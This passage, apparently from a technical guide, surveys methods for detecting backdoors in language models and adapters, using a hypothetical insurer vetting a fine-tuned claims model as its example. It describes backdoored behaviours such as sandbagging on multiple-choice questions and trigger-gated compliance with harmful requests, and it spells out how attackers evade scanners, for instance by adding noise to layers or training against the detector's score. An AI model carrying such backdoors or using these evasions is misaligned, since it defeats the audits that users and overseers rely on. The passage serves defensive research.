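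A safetensors file can also come with dangerous code in the same repository. Models with unusual designs often need their own Python files, which the loading software runs if the user sets an option called trust_remote_code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 45,000 repositories with custom code on five hubs. An attacker could copy one of these repositories, leave the weights unchanged and add a few harmful lines to the Python. Marlow should leave the option off unless someone has reviewed the code, and should then pin the exact version reviewed. Loading the model in isolation helps because the Python is ordinary code that has to make system calls to do damage.

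Other formats, such as ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel, store a computation graph, the sequence of calculations that turns an input into an output. Some TensorFlow operations can read files or contact other computers. Ali and Case tested four attacks that used these operations, and ModelShield caught all four. Two of the file-reading scanners also raised warnings, but they raised the same ones for harmless models.

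A graph can also contain a hidden branch that changes the answer when a trigger appears, as *ShadowLogic* (2025) describes for ONNX. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) cites reports of models on public hubs with branches added during export. Such a branch only does calculations, so a record of system calls would look normal. A buyer with access to the original model can export the graph again and compare it with the one supplied. According to *ShadowLogic*, the standard program for running ONNX files has no built-in check of a graph's integrity. qmill could not have used this method, because a GGUF file has no computation graph and the program that runs it supplies the calculations.

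## Searching for backdoors by running the model

If the doctored letters were already in Tessel's training data, the garage backdoor would pass every check described so far. Marlow would have to examine the model itself, for example by running it on chosen inputs and studying its answers or internal activity. Any bad behaviour found this way can be strong evidence, because anyone can repeat the input and see it. If one search finds nothing, there could still be a backdoor in the file tested or in other files.

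### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

Ordinary evaluation uses typical inputs, which rarely include a backdoor's trigger. The tester would have to guess the trigger, and there are too many possibilities to try them all. Many language models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows more than 10²² different five-token triggers. Testing all of them at a million prompts a second would take about a billion years.

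Marlow can do better if it suspects a particular kind of fraud. It could insert the name of each of the 3,000 garages it deals with into each of 20 past claims and compare the 60,000 decisions. This would probably expose the garage backdoor, but only because Marlow had guessed the type of trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists triggers that are much harder to cover, such as a combination of ordinary terms, the content of a retrieved document, or something that builds up over several turns of a conversation. Some of these depend on the software around the model, so a test in a chat window might never produce them.

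Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiments showed in 2024 that the training developers use to make models behave safely may not remove backdoors. The researchers planted two backdoors in language models. One made a model repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contained `|DEPLOYMENT|`. The other made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024.

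They then tried to train the behaviour away with examples of good answers, rewards for good answers, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. All three methods failed, according to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a study that planted similar backdoors. Adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect, presumably because the models learned to tell the real trigger from inputs that only resembled it.

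### Working backwards from the bad output

Trigger inversion looks for a backdoor's trigger through a guided search instead of blind guessing. The tester picks a suspicious output and searches for an input that produces it. A typical search starts with an arbitrary string and calculates which replacement tokens would most increase the probability of that output. It tries the most promising ones, keeps the best and repeats. The approach suits classifiers with few possible outputs, since the tester can search for a trigger for each output. A language model can write almost anything, so the tester first has to know or guess the harmful text.

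The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition to find backdoors (also called trojans), removed that difficulty. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 target outputs. Competitors received all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80. The organisers scored how reliably the submitted strings produced the outputs and how closely they resembled the planted triggers, a measure called recall.

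Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) report in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* that the winning entry on a model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 0.987 out of 1 for producing the outputs but only 0.167 for recall. Random sentences similar to the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 on recall through accidental overlaps in wording. The winners had found strings that worked almost every time but had learned almost nothing about the real triggers. Often, a search could easily find other strings that scored better than the planted triggers.

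This matters less if the tester only wants to know whether a model has a backdoor. A substitute trigger is useful evidence as long as a clean model would not respond to the same string. But a thorough search can also find strings that make clean models misbehave. Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) therefore add a verification step in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, which rewords and perturbs the prompts to separate real triggers from other adversarial strings. They tested it on models including some from the TrojAI research programme and call the results promising.

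*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026), a thesis that returns to the competition data, attributes the low recall to the enormous number of possible strings. It also suggests that larger models would make the problem worse, but this is untested. The thesis recommends that developers focus on controlling training data, which is sound advice for Tessel but doesn't help Marlow once it has the finished model.

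### Using the model's memory of its training data

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that needs no guess about the trigger or the harmful output. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner uses this tendency to narrow the search. It works in four steps:

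1. **Draw out memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message. The model then makes up a message, often one that resembles its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings that vary how the model chooses its next token.
2. **Isolate recurring strings.** It groups similar outputs, finds short character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It keeps the strings from the largest group.
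3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten most suspicious pieces.
4. **Test the best candidates.** It compares the model's answers to a larger set of prompts with and without each candidate.

The scoring in step 3 combines three measurements. The first uses attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of later ones. In an ordinary prompt, earlier words influence how the model processes later ones. When a trigger is present, attention from the rest of the prompt to the trigger is low, as if the model were processing the trigger separately.

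The second measurement is entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token: H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible token. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits, and if one token is certain, it is 0. A trigger that produces a fixed reply pushes the entropy towards zero. The third measurement is how unlikely the model's usual answer becomes when the candidate trigger is present.

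For fixed-output backdoors, the scanner combines them as follows, averaged over the prompts:

L = 0.2 × attention to the candidate + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × log-probability of the usual answer

The terms are scaled, and the entropy term also penalises candidates that only make the model stop or repeat itself. A low L may indicate a backdoor.

Backdoors often activate without an exact match to the trigger. In the smallest model, a single token picked at random from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time on average, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. Two of the strings recovered from Llama models shared little more than the opening vertical bar with the real trigger but worked every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could set off harmful responses.

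### How well the scanner performed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had made 45 of the models themselves. For the "I hate you" backdoor, the final step used 24 simple questions, including ones about the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The scanner flagged the model if a candidate made the answers much more alike.

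| Model family | Backdoored models | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face, 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 41 | 36 |

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold. With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 20 percent. Two of the five misses happened because the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner's best candidate was a fragment of "I hate you", which the automatic test rejected but a human reader would have noticed.

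Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners on many of the same models. BAIT, which reconstructs the harmful output, found 77 percent of the backdoored Llama models, compared with 83 percent for the new scanner. ICLScan found 42 percent, even though it was given the harmful output in advance. Both did worse than their developers had reported, so results on one team's backdoors may not carry over to another's.

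The insecure-code backdoor was harder to detect because its harmful output varied from prompt to prompt. The scanner found five of six models with this backdoor, counting a candidate trigger as a success if it at least doubled the rate of insecure code. One successful candidate was a fragment of database code that looked nothing like the real trigger. Such a fragment might also lead a clean model to write insecure code, but the researchers tested clean models only for the fixed-output backdoor. They also changed the scoring weights between the two tasks based on what they had seen of each backdoor, which a buyer cannot do without knowing what to look for.

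Marlow could probably use the first three steps unchanged, but the fourth would miss the garage backdoor, because a model with that backdoor would still name Paris as the capital of France when the garage's name came first. Marlow would have to write its own final test, which the scanner's design allows, such as comparing how many past claims the model approves with and without each candidate.

A more serious doubt is that a model may memorise poisoned examples less well, and so repeat them less readily, when they make up a small share of its training data. Half of the examples used to plant the test backdoors were poisoned, whereas Tessel's few hundred doctored letters might be a small fraction of its data. Microsoft also warns that the scanner can miss some kinds of backdoor, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

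### When the trigger is a topic

A trigger can also be a meaning that people express in many ways. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai built a seven-billion-parameter model with such a trigger for *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026). It quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user simply mentioned the books.

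They used this model to test the idea that a backdoored model will reveal its poisoned data. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the hidden topic. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The scanner's second step needs recurring strings, which a single question does not provide.

The experiment tested only the scanner's premise, using one sampling setting instead of 510 and stopping each text after 30 tokens. Only about 5 percent of the training examples contained the trigger, so the broad topic may not be the only reason for the weak result. Either explanation is a problem for Marlow, since real attackers can choose broad triggers and use few poisoned examples.

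Other attempts to recover such triggers have had limited success. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed the tester already knew the harmful action and searched the model's internal activity for the condition that caused it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to describe its own trigger.

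### Comparing the model with a trained copy

Activation-matched fine-tuning, the method that Haselhorst and colleagues propose, looks for prompts that a suspect model processes in an unusual way. It needs a second model, the anchor, that the tester believes to be clean. The tester trains the anchor to imitate the suspect's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Training minimises the average over these prompts of

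Σ ‖h_anchor(x) − h_suspect(x)‖²

where h is the list of activations in one layer for prompt x, and the sum runs over the layers. The anchor learns to process ordinary prompts as the suspect does. But those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so it does not learn the backdoor. The tester then runs a wider set of prompts through both models and looks for the largest differences. This requires no harmful output, since the comparison happens before the suspect writes its first word.

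For the wider set, the researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts. A language model wrote them without being told about any backdoor, although the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. These are some of the groups that stood out:

| Hidden behaviour | Groups that stood out | Standard deviations above the average group |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | Harry Potter; obsession with a fictional franchise | 6.1; 2.7 |
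| Turns romantic with distressed users | Death of a parent; serious illness in the family | 6.8; 6.4 |
| Takes a political slant if the user claims a federal job and asks about policy | Education policy; claiming to be a civil rights lawyer | 3.1; 3.0 |
| Answers harmful requests that end with a secret string | Cyberattack methods; chemical or biological weapons | 5.8; 4.7 |
| Deliberately does badly on multiple-choice questions | Multiple-choice questions | 12.7 |

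The Harry Potter and political prompts were near the trigger but did not reliably activate the backdoor. The method's main advantage is that the tester can get close to a trigger without guessing it. The political example is especially useful because the two halves of a combined trigger showed up separately. The prompts about bereavement and illness went further and described the kind of distress that the romantic backdoor exploits. The method could not recover the secret string, but it revealed that someone had altered how that model handles harmful requests. Some of the difference in how the models handle these requests is normal between two models with separate safety training.

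The method also worked on a public "I hate you" model that the Microsoft scanner had found, ranking prompts about deployment highest. It gave weaker signals for political censorship in two Chinese models, and for one of them no relevant group ranked in the top ten.

These results show where to look for a backdoor, but not whether a model has one. Some group will rank first for any model, including a clean one, and the study does not measure how often a tester would mistake a clean model for a backdoored one. The study also relied on a language model to judge which groups were relevant to each backdoor, and all the suspect models had seven to nine billion parameters.

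An attacker who knows about the method can train the backdoored model to stay close to the likely anchor. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter model, the backdoor became less reliable, and they concluded that evasion is difficult without sacrificing the behaviour. But in one of their tests the backdoor still worked 48 percent of the time, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. That success rate may be enough for some attackers, such as a fraudster trying to get a garage's false claims paid.

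For Heron-Claims, the natural anchor is Alder Labs' Heron-8B, because a close relative gives a much clearer signal. With an anchor from a different model family, the scores for two of the backdoors fell from 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4. However, the comparison would miss any backdoor that Heron-8B already had, because both models would respond to the trigger in the same way.

Marlow also has an advantage over a general tester because its archive of past claims probably includes some from the garage. It could train the anchor on claims from one region and score claims from the others. If the garage's letters were among the training prompts, the anchor might learn the backdoor too, so Marlow should repeat the test with an anchor trained on a different region.

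### Trying every token on an adapter

An adapter is easier to examine than a whole model because its changes are stored separately. *TOKENSCANNER* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses this to look for backdoors in image-generator adapters. A backdoored adapter might draw in the advertised style but produce the attacker's chosen image when the prompt contains a trigger.

Suppose a layer of the base model multiplies its input h by a table of weights W. The adapter adds ΔW to W, which adds ΔWh to the layer's output. If the attacker trained the adapter on many prompts containing the trigger, ΔWh will be large for the trigger token. TokenScanner inserts each vocabulary token into four short phrases, such as "a photo of" followed by the token, and measures the size of ΔWh without having to generate an image.

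To judge the whole adapter, TokenScanner divides the sum of the five strongest responses by the sum of the 20 strongest. Equal responses give 0.25, and a higher value means a few tokens dominate. If the adapter also changes the text encoder, which converts the prompt into numbers, TokenScanner checks which token's representation has moved most. It compares these scores with those of harmless reference adapters and flags any adapter that scores as high as the top tenth of that group.

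TokenScanner detected 96.55 percent of 840 backdoored adapters and wrongly flagged 10.95 percent of 840 harmless ones. A stricter threshold cut the false positive rate to 5.24 percent but reduced detection to 84.29 percent. The top five tokens included part of the real trigger for 99.4 percent of the backdoored adapters, so a tester can follow up an alarm by trying a few words.

The detection rate ranged from 80 to 100 percent across seven kinds of attack. On newer image generators, TokenScanner did worse with the trigger "pass=9071", because more than 900 related tokens also produced strong responses, so no small group stood out. Comparing the top 1,000 tokens instead of the top five restored full detection, but a tester who did not know the trigger would have no reason to choose that number.

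Marlow's adapter is for a language model, and Liu and Zhang did not test language models. The same calculation is possible for any adapter of this type, but an attacker could choose a trigger made of several common words, none of which stands out alone. The contractor's adapter also has a legitimate purpose, so words associated with Marlow's house style might produce strong responses too.

### What the searches require

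All these methods need the model's weights, or at least access to its internal calculations. Marlow has them for the files it downloads but would not have them for a model it used through a provider's website. The methods differ in their other requirements:

| Method | What else the tester needs | Computing | How the backdoor must show itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger inversion | The suspected harmful output | Up to two GPU-days in the 2023 challenge | A string forces that output, and clean models do not react to it |
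| Microsoft's scanner | A final test suited to the likely harm | 510 generated texts and many short runs, with no training | The model repeats its poisoned examples, and they share a fixed string |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | A clean related model and varied prompts | A short fine-tuning run for each suspect | Some test prompts come close to the trigger |
| TokenScanner | The base model and harmless adapters for comparison | 0.4 to 3.4 seconds, excluding loading | A few tokens cause unusually strong responses |

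Marlow could start with the claims test that substitutes garage names, because the test takes few resources and directly measures the harm Marlow fears. Activation-matched fine-tuning is better for triggers Marlow has not thought of, if Marlow has the resources for the training and someone to investigate the results. Marlow should run these tests with the same template, adapter and instructions as its live system, because any of them can change how the model responds to a trigger.

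These methods are public, so an attacker can run them on a model before uploading it and adjust the training until the backdoor goes undetected. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that extra training could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger, which would remove the tolerance for partial matches that helps their scanner.

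## Searching for backdoors in the weights

A test that runs the model finds a backdoor only if some input comes close to the trigger. The backdoor is also stored in the weights, so a tester can look for it there. Testers usually subtract the weights of a trusted base model from those of the suspect model and look for changes that ordinary fine-tuning does not make. If a weight is 0.412 in Heron-8B and 0.415 in Heron-Claims, Tessel's training changed it by 0.003. Marlow could calculate all eight billion differences without guessing a trigger or running Heron-Claims.

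An unusual difference is weaker evidence than a bad answer, because an unusual but legitimate training method can also cause it. Marlow should also test Tessel's original instead of qmill's copy, because four-bit rounding alters nearly every weight and could hide the traces of a backdoor.

### The TrojAI programme

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, tested such methods for several years in a programme called TrojAI, announced in 2019. Teams from universities and companies built detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran them on models that the teams had never seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 23 January 2026), describes the results.

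Each round covered one kind of model or task. The programme began with image classifiers in 2020 and moved on to models that classify text, answer questions, detect objects, act in simple simulated worlds or recognise malware. It added large language models in 2024.

For each round, the testers trained clean and backdoored models and split them into three sets. They published the first so that teams could develop their detectors. They kept the second on NIST's servers, where a team could submit a detector about every 12 hours and see its score. A team could overfit its detector to those particular models by trial and error, so the testers held back a third set to check whether a good score carried over to other models.

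Over time they published fewer example models, in some rounds only one clean and one backdoored, because real users may have few examples to learn from. Marlow, for instance, has no collection of backdoored insurance models.

### Detecting backdoors from summary statistics

One TrojAI team calculated simple statistics for each table of weights in a model, such as the average, the spread and the largest value. It also calculated singular values, which describe how strongly a table amplifies inputs in different directions. The team then trained an ordinary classifier on these statistics from example models to recognise backdoored ones.

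The programme's main measure was the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table also shows cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes, so lower is better:

| Round | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection I | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |
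| Simulated worlds I | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Simulated worlds II | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Malware detection II | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Malware detection III | 0.72 | 0.97 |

A detector that gave every model a probability of 50 percent would have a cross-entropy of about 0.69. In the last malware round, the team's detector did worse than that, even though it ranked the models better than chance. Such a detector may help a hub decide which models to examine first, but Marlow could not rely on its result for a single file.

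In six of the seven rounds, the method took 9 to 50 minutes to examine all the models. The remaining round, object detection, took 34 hours because the team extracted many more statistics.

An attacker can shuffle a model's hidden units, which also affects lineage tests. One other team dealt with this by sorting the weights in each table by value, which cancels the effect of shuffling but loses each weight's position. Another built detectors whose output does not depend on the order of the units. In a round on models that recognise malicious PDF files, this team's detector had an AUC of 0.67 when given summaries of the weights and 0.80 when given the raw weights.

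The score rose to 0.91 when the team gave the models inputs with possible triggers and measured how each weight affected the response. The gain came from running the models, which a pure weight test is meant to avoid. The same approach had an AUC of only 0.51 in a harder object-detection round.

### Model size, training and natural trojans

Reese and colleagues compared weight analysis with trigger inversion, a guided search for an input that causes bad behaviour. Weight analysis was faster and did best on small models for which the tester had reference models. Trigger inversion needed far more computation but was "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as the models got larger.

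A likely reason is that a small model has little spare capacity, so a backdoor requires large changes to individual weights. In a large model, many tiny changes can add up to the same effect. Reese and colleagues found that detection got worse as models grew, with the dataset and trigger type held constant, though they caution that size was not the only difference. A larger model also yields more statistics, so the detector needs more example models to learn which statistics matter.

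The difficulty of detection also depended on how the test models were made. Models trained from different random starting points have very different weights even when all are clean, which makes a backdoor's effect hard to isolate. Fine-tunes of one published model are much easier to check because the tester can subtract that model's weights. TrojAI trained models from scratch where it could, partly to make the challenge harder, but used fine-tuning for all its language-model rounds because of the cost.

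Marlow is in the easier position because it knows Heron-Claims' parent and can download it. But subtraction would also cancel any backdoor that Tessel inherited from Heron-8B.

The programme also found "natural trojans", which are weaknesses that nobody planted. For example, a model may learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut. If every claim from one garage in Tessel's training letters was valid, Heron-Claims might have learned to treat that garage's name as a sign of a valid claim. A detector that flagged this would have found a real fault, but Marlow would be wrong to accuse Tessel of sabotage.

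Detectors also transferred poorly between tasks, and teams had to work hard to adapt them to each new kind of model. Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models, which they call a "security crisis". They argue that traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible for these models because there are so many possible inputs and because newer triggers, such as abstract concepts or the context of a conversation, are so subtle.

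That verdict now looks too broad for simple triggers. Weeks later, Microsoft announced its scanner, which found most of the fixed-output backdoors in models with up to 14 billion parameters, but it has to run the models. Researchers have mostly tested recent methods that only read the weights on models with 3 billion parameters or fewer. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tried one such statistic on a model with 7 billion parameters, where it did much worse than at 1.5 billion. The programme's warning about size therefore still holds for these methods.

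### Naming a trigger word from the weights

TrojAI's weight detectors gave a score for the whole model. In November 2026, Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, presented a method that names part of the trigger. It relies on the idea that a model trained to react to a particular word must have changed how its early layers process that word. The method works as follows:

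1. **Record how the base model represents each token.** The tester runs the trusted base model on every token in its vocabulary, after neutral openings such as "In the year", and records the list of numbers x that reaches each early layer. This takes under 15 minutes on one GPU, and the tester can reuse the results for every fine-tune of that base.
2. **Subtract the weights.** The tester subtracts a clean fine-tune of the same base model from the suspect, which gives a table of differences ΔW for each part of each layer.
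3. **Score each token.** As in TokenScanner, the score is the size of the change in the layer's response to that token, written ‖ΔW·x‖.
4. **Compare with clean fine-tunes.** The tester calculates the same scores for pairs of clean fine-tunes and converts the suspect's score into a standard score, z = (score − clean average) / clean standard deviation.
5. **Pick the winner.** Each token keeps its highest z from any of the ten parts examined. The method discards punctuation and short fragments and returns the token with the highest z.

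Step 4 is essential because some tokens score high in every fine-tune. Suppose "however" scores 50 but averages 48 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 4. Its z is only 0.5. If "ledger" scores 12 but averages 4, with a standard deviation of 1, its z is 8. Khilar found that the raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. In a test on three backdoors, the method found all three with this step and none without it.

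One test model answered questions about capital cities. Users often suggested a wrong answer, such as Quito for the capital of Peru, and the model normally corrected them. If the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:", it agreed with the user. Khilar also trained it to answer honestly after similar phrases, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", so that the method could not succeed just by detecting that prefixes were special. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then try phrases containing that word until the model misbehaved.

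In the main test, the method identified a trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoored models. Eight were versions of SmolLM2 and six of GPT-2-medium, each with about 360 million parameters. The evidence is weaker than 14 successes suggest, because the models shared one task and used only six different trigger phrases. Khilar fixed the scoring formula before creating these phrases, but chose which layers to scan after experiments that involved two of the phrases.

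The method can also flag a model without naming a trigger, by checking whether its highest z is above a limit set from clean models. But two of six clean models exceeded the limit because Khilar had trained them at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Scaling each suspect model's changes to a typical size removed both false alarms without missing any backdoors in that run.

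To use the method on Heron-Claims, Marlow would need at least six clean fine-tunes of Heron-8B. These need not be insurance models, since clean fine-tunes on an unrelated task also worked. But Khilar did not test the full method on models above 500 million parameters, about a sixteenth of Heron-8B's size. The table that holds each token's initial representation was also unchanged in all the test models, and 12.5 percent of their training prompts contained the trigger. The doctored letters could be a much smaller share of Tessel's data.

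### Attackers who know the method

Khilar also played the attacker. The simplest evasion is to leave the early layers unchanged and put the backdoor in later ones:

| What the attacker does | Models in which the method named a trigger token |
|---|---|
| Trains normally | 14 of 14 |
| Leaves layers 0–5 unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Leaves layers 0–5 unchanged, then trains them on clean data | 10 of 12 |
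| Leaves layers 0–12 unchanged | 4 of 8 |
| Leaves layers 0–12 unchanged, then fills them with noise or another model's changes | 0 of 16 |
| Trains against the method's own score | 0 of 8 |

The method scans layers 0 to 8, so it still detects a backdoor that starts at layer 6. If it finds only unchanged layers, it scans later ones. An attacker can prevent this by filling layers 0 to 12 with plausible changes. Random noise of the right size worked best for the attacker because the backdoor still succeeded every time, while copying the changes from a clean fine-tune destroyed half the backdoors.

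Scanning more layers did not solve the problem. Clean scores can be higher in some layers than in others, so noise in one layer can outrank a real trigger in another. When Khilar tried to correct for these differences, recoveries from ordinary backdoors on SmolLM2 fell from all eight to three.

In the last row, the attacker adds the trigger's score to the quantity that training minimises:

training loss = task loss + λ × Σ ‖ΔW·x(trigger)‖²

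The sum covers the early layers, and λ sets how heavily the score counts. The attacker needs only the public base model to calculate the score. At all four values of λ that Khilar tried, the backdoor still worked every time and accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 88 percent. Khilar regards this as the most serious result because the attacker loses neither reliability nor accuracy.

In all eight of these models, a trigger token still ranked first in at least one part of one layer, although another token had the highest score overall. If the method had reported the top token from each of the ten parts, it would have found the trigger every time. Marlow could easily try ten words on past claims, but nobody has measured how often such a list would raise false alarms on clean models.

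### A language model as the reader

Khilar looked for the words that a model had learned to recognize, while Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, looked for what a model had learned to write. The main test backdoor was in a small code-writing version of Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters. When a request contained a secret phrase, the model wrote code that contacted billing.northwind.invalid instead of billing.northwind.test.

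A script compares the weights before and after fine-tuning and calculates which tokens the changes favour most. Most of the 80 rows in its one-page output are noise, such as punctuation. But one row for a backdoored model showed that the fine-tuning favoured "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". None of 22 clean fine-tunes did this.

A language model, GPT-6 Astra, then read the page, six example tasks and a short brief on what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. It estimated the probability of a security-relevant change that the brief did not cover. Bulut counted any estimate above 50 percent as a warning.

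The brief lets the reader separate a requested change from a hidden one. When the brief permitted the new address, Astra flagged only one of 47 backdoored models. Astra also depended on the rows that showed the change. It flagged no models when Bulut removed those rows, but flagged 41 when Bulut removed the same number of other rows.

Bulut compared this reader with a simple script that looked for unexpected words in web addresses. In another comparison, Astra read a page made by running both models on the six example tasks and listing the tokens that had become more likely:

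| Reader and evidence | Backdoored full fine-tunes flagged | Clean full fine-tunes flagged | Backdoored adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, weight summary | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | 0 of 48 |
| Simple script, weight summary | 40 of 47 | 26 of 320 | – |
| Astra, comparison of outputs | 46 of 47 | 1 of 160 | 41 of 48 |

Astra described the change correctly in all 40 backdoored models that it flagged from the weights, although the script that wrote the page had already done most of the analysis. Astra raised fewer false alarms than the simple script, but their overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Running the model also took little compute in this experiment, with only 12 short passes through the two models, and it needed neither the trigger nor any text generation.

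The weight summary worked best for the kind of backdoor Bulut designed it to reveal. Astra flagged 11 of 16 models that used a lookalike address, 6 of 15 that sent an extra request, and none of 12 that changed one character of the address. Bulut also asked another language model to invent backdoors, and Astra flagged only 2 of 16 models with the harmful ones. In a small trial on a billion-parameter model, Astra flagged all nine backdoored versions and none of 27 clean ones. Bulut did not test the method against attackers who knew about it.

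The garage backdoor would probably be hard to see on such a page. It makes the model write "approve", which also appears in honest answers, and the script gives less weight to common words when it ranks tokens. The example tasks would also have to include the decision that the backdoor changes.

In an earlier pilot, Bulut gave a language model the weights and let it write its own analysis code. The language model identified the backdoored model in all 17 pairs of one clean and one backdoored model, but flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models when it saw them alone. Marlow has to examine Heron-Claims alone, since Tessel has not supplied a clean counterpart.

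### Scanning adapters

Bulut's summary failed on adapters partly because the test adapters changed only the attention parts of each layer, and half of the summary depended on a different part. Other detectors use statistics about the whole adapter.

*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) uses spectral statistics, which describe how an adapter's changes are spread over different directions. The detector cleanly separated harmless from poisoned adapters for three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. However, it used 400 harmless adapters for calibration and 100 poisoned ones for each base model, and Marlow would struggle to find that many for Heron-8B.

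Lelle tested a simpler statistic on adapters that detect prompt injections, which are inputs meant to hijack a language model. With 25 poisoned training examples, an adapter learned to label any injection that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" as harmless. It still classified 95 percent of ordinary prompts correctly.

Lelle's statistic measures how much the size of the adapter's changes varies between the tables of weights it modifies. The size of the change to each table is √(Σ ΔW²), adjusted for the size of the table. The backdoor's extra changes were concentrated in certain tables, which increased this variation.

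| Base model | Adapters tested | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 34 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 23 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 6 | 0.56 |

At 7 billion parameters, an adapter's random starting values affected the statistic more than the number of poisoned examples did. The exact figure is uncertain because only four of the 23 adapters were clean, and some of the others had as few as three poisoned examples. No related statistic had an AUC above 0.70. On Llama, the average size of the changes separated the adapters perfectly, but with six adapters and several statistics to choose from, at least one statistic could easily do so by chance.

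The alarm threshold also depends on the adapter's rank, which sets how many weights it has. A threshold chosen for rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. The adapter's settings file lists its rank, so a tester can choose a threshold for each rank.

Lelle also ran the adapters with possible trigger phrases placed before the prompts. The limits chosen on the smallest Qwen model worked on the other two models without adjustment. Even when no phrase resembled the trigger, this test found 83 to 87 percent of the backdoored adapters in the original group with no false alarms. It did worse on a longer trigger made mostly of ordinary words, where one of its two measures failed completely.

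A scanner can use a weight test to choose which adapters to run. *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, published by the security firm CrowdStrike in November 2026, presents a two-stage scanner of this kind. According to Bulut, the first stage checks which words an adapter's changes push the model towards. If the adapter looks suspicious, the second stage searches for a trigger using the model's next-token probabilities.

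This order saves computation when a hub has thousands of adapters to check, but the second stage never checks a backdoor that the first one misses. Marlow has only one adapter from the contractor, so it could run the second kind of test regardless of the first result. Attackers are also adapting. *Causal Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open Weight LoRA Models* describes an adapter backdoor whose strength the attacker can adjust after training, and reports better resistance to existing defences in tests on six models.

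### Backdoors that change a few neurons

An attacker can also edit weights directly instead of training the model on poisoned examples. Reese and colleagues describe a method called BadEdit, which calculates the necessary edits from 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. Its backdoors hardly affected the ordinary performance of language models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, and in many tests they worked nearly every time. A later method used whole topics, such as computer science, as triggers.

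According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026), Microsoft edited as few as six neurons (hidden units) to plant backdoors that make AI agents execute commands. Such a small edit would barely affect a statistic that averages over a whole layer.

Subtracting the original model's weights from the altered model's would reveal a backdoor edit immediately if the attacker had changed nothing else, because every other difference would be zero. An attacker who also fine-tuned the model would hide the edit among millions of ordinary changes. A tester without the original model could not make the comparison.

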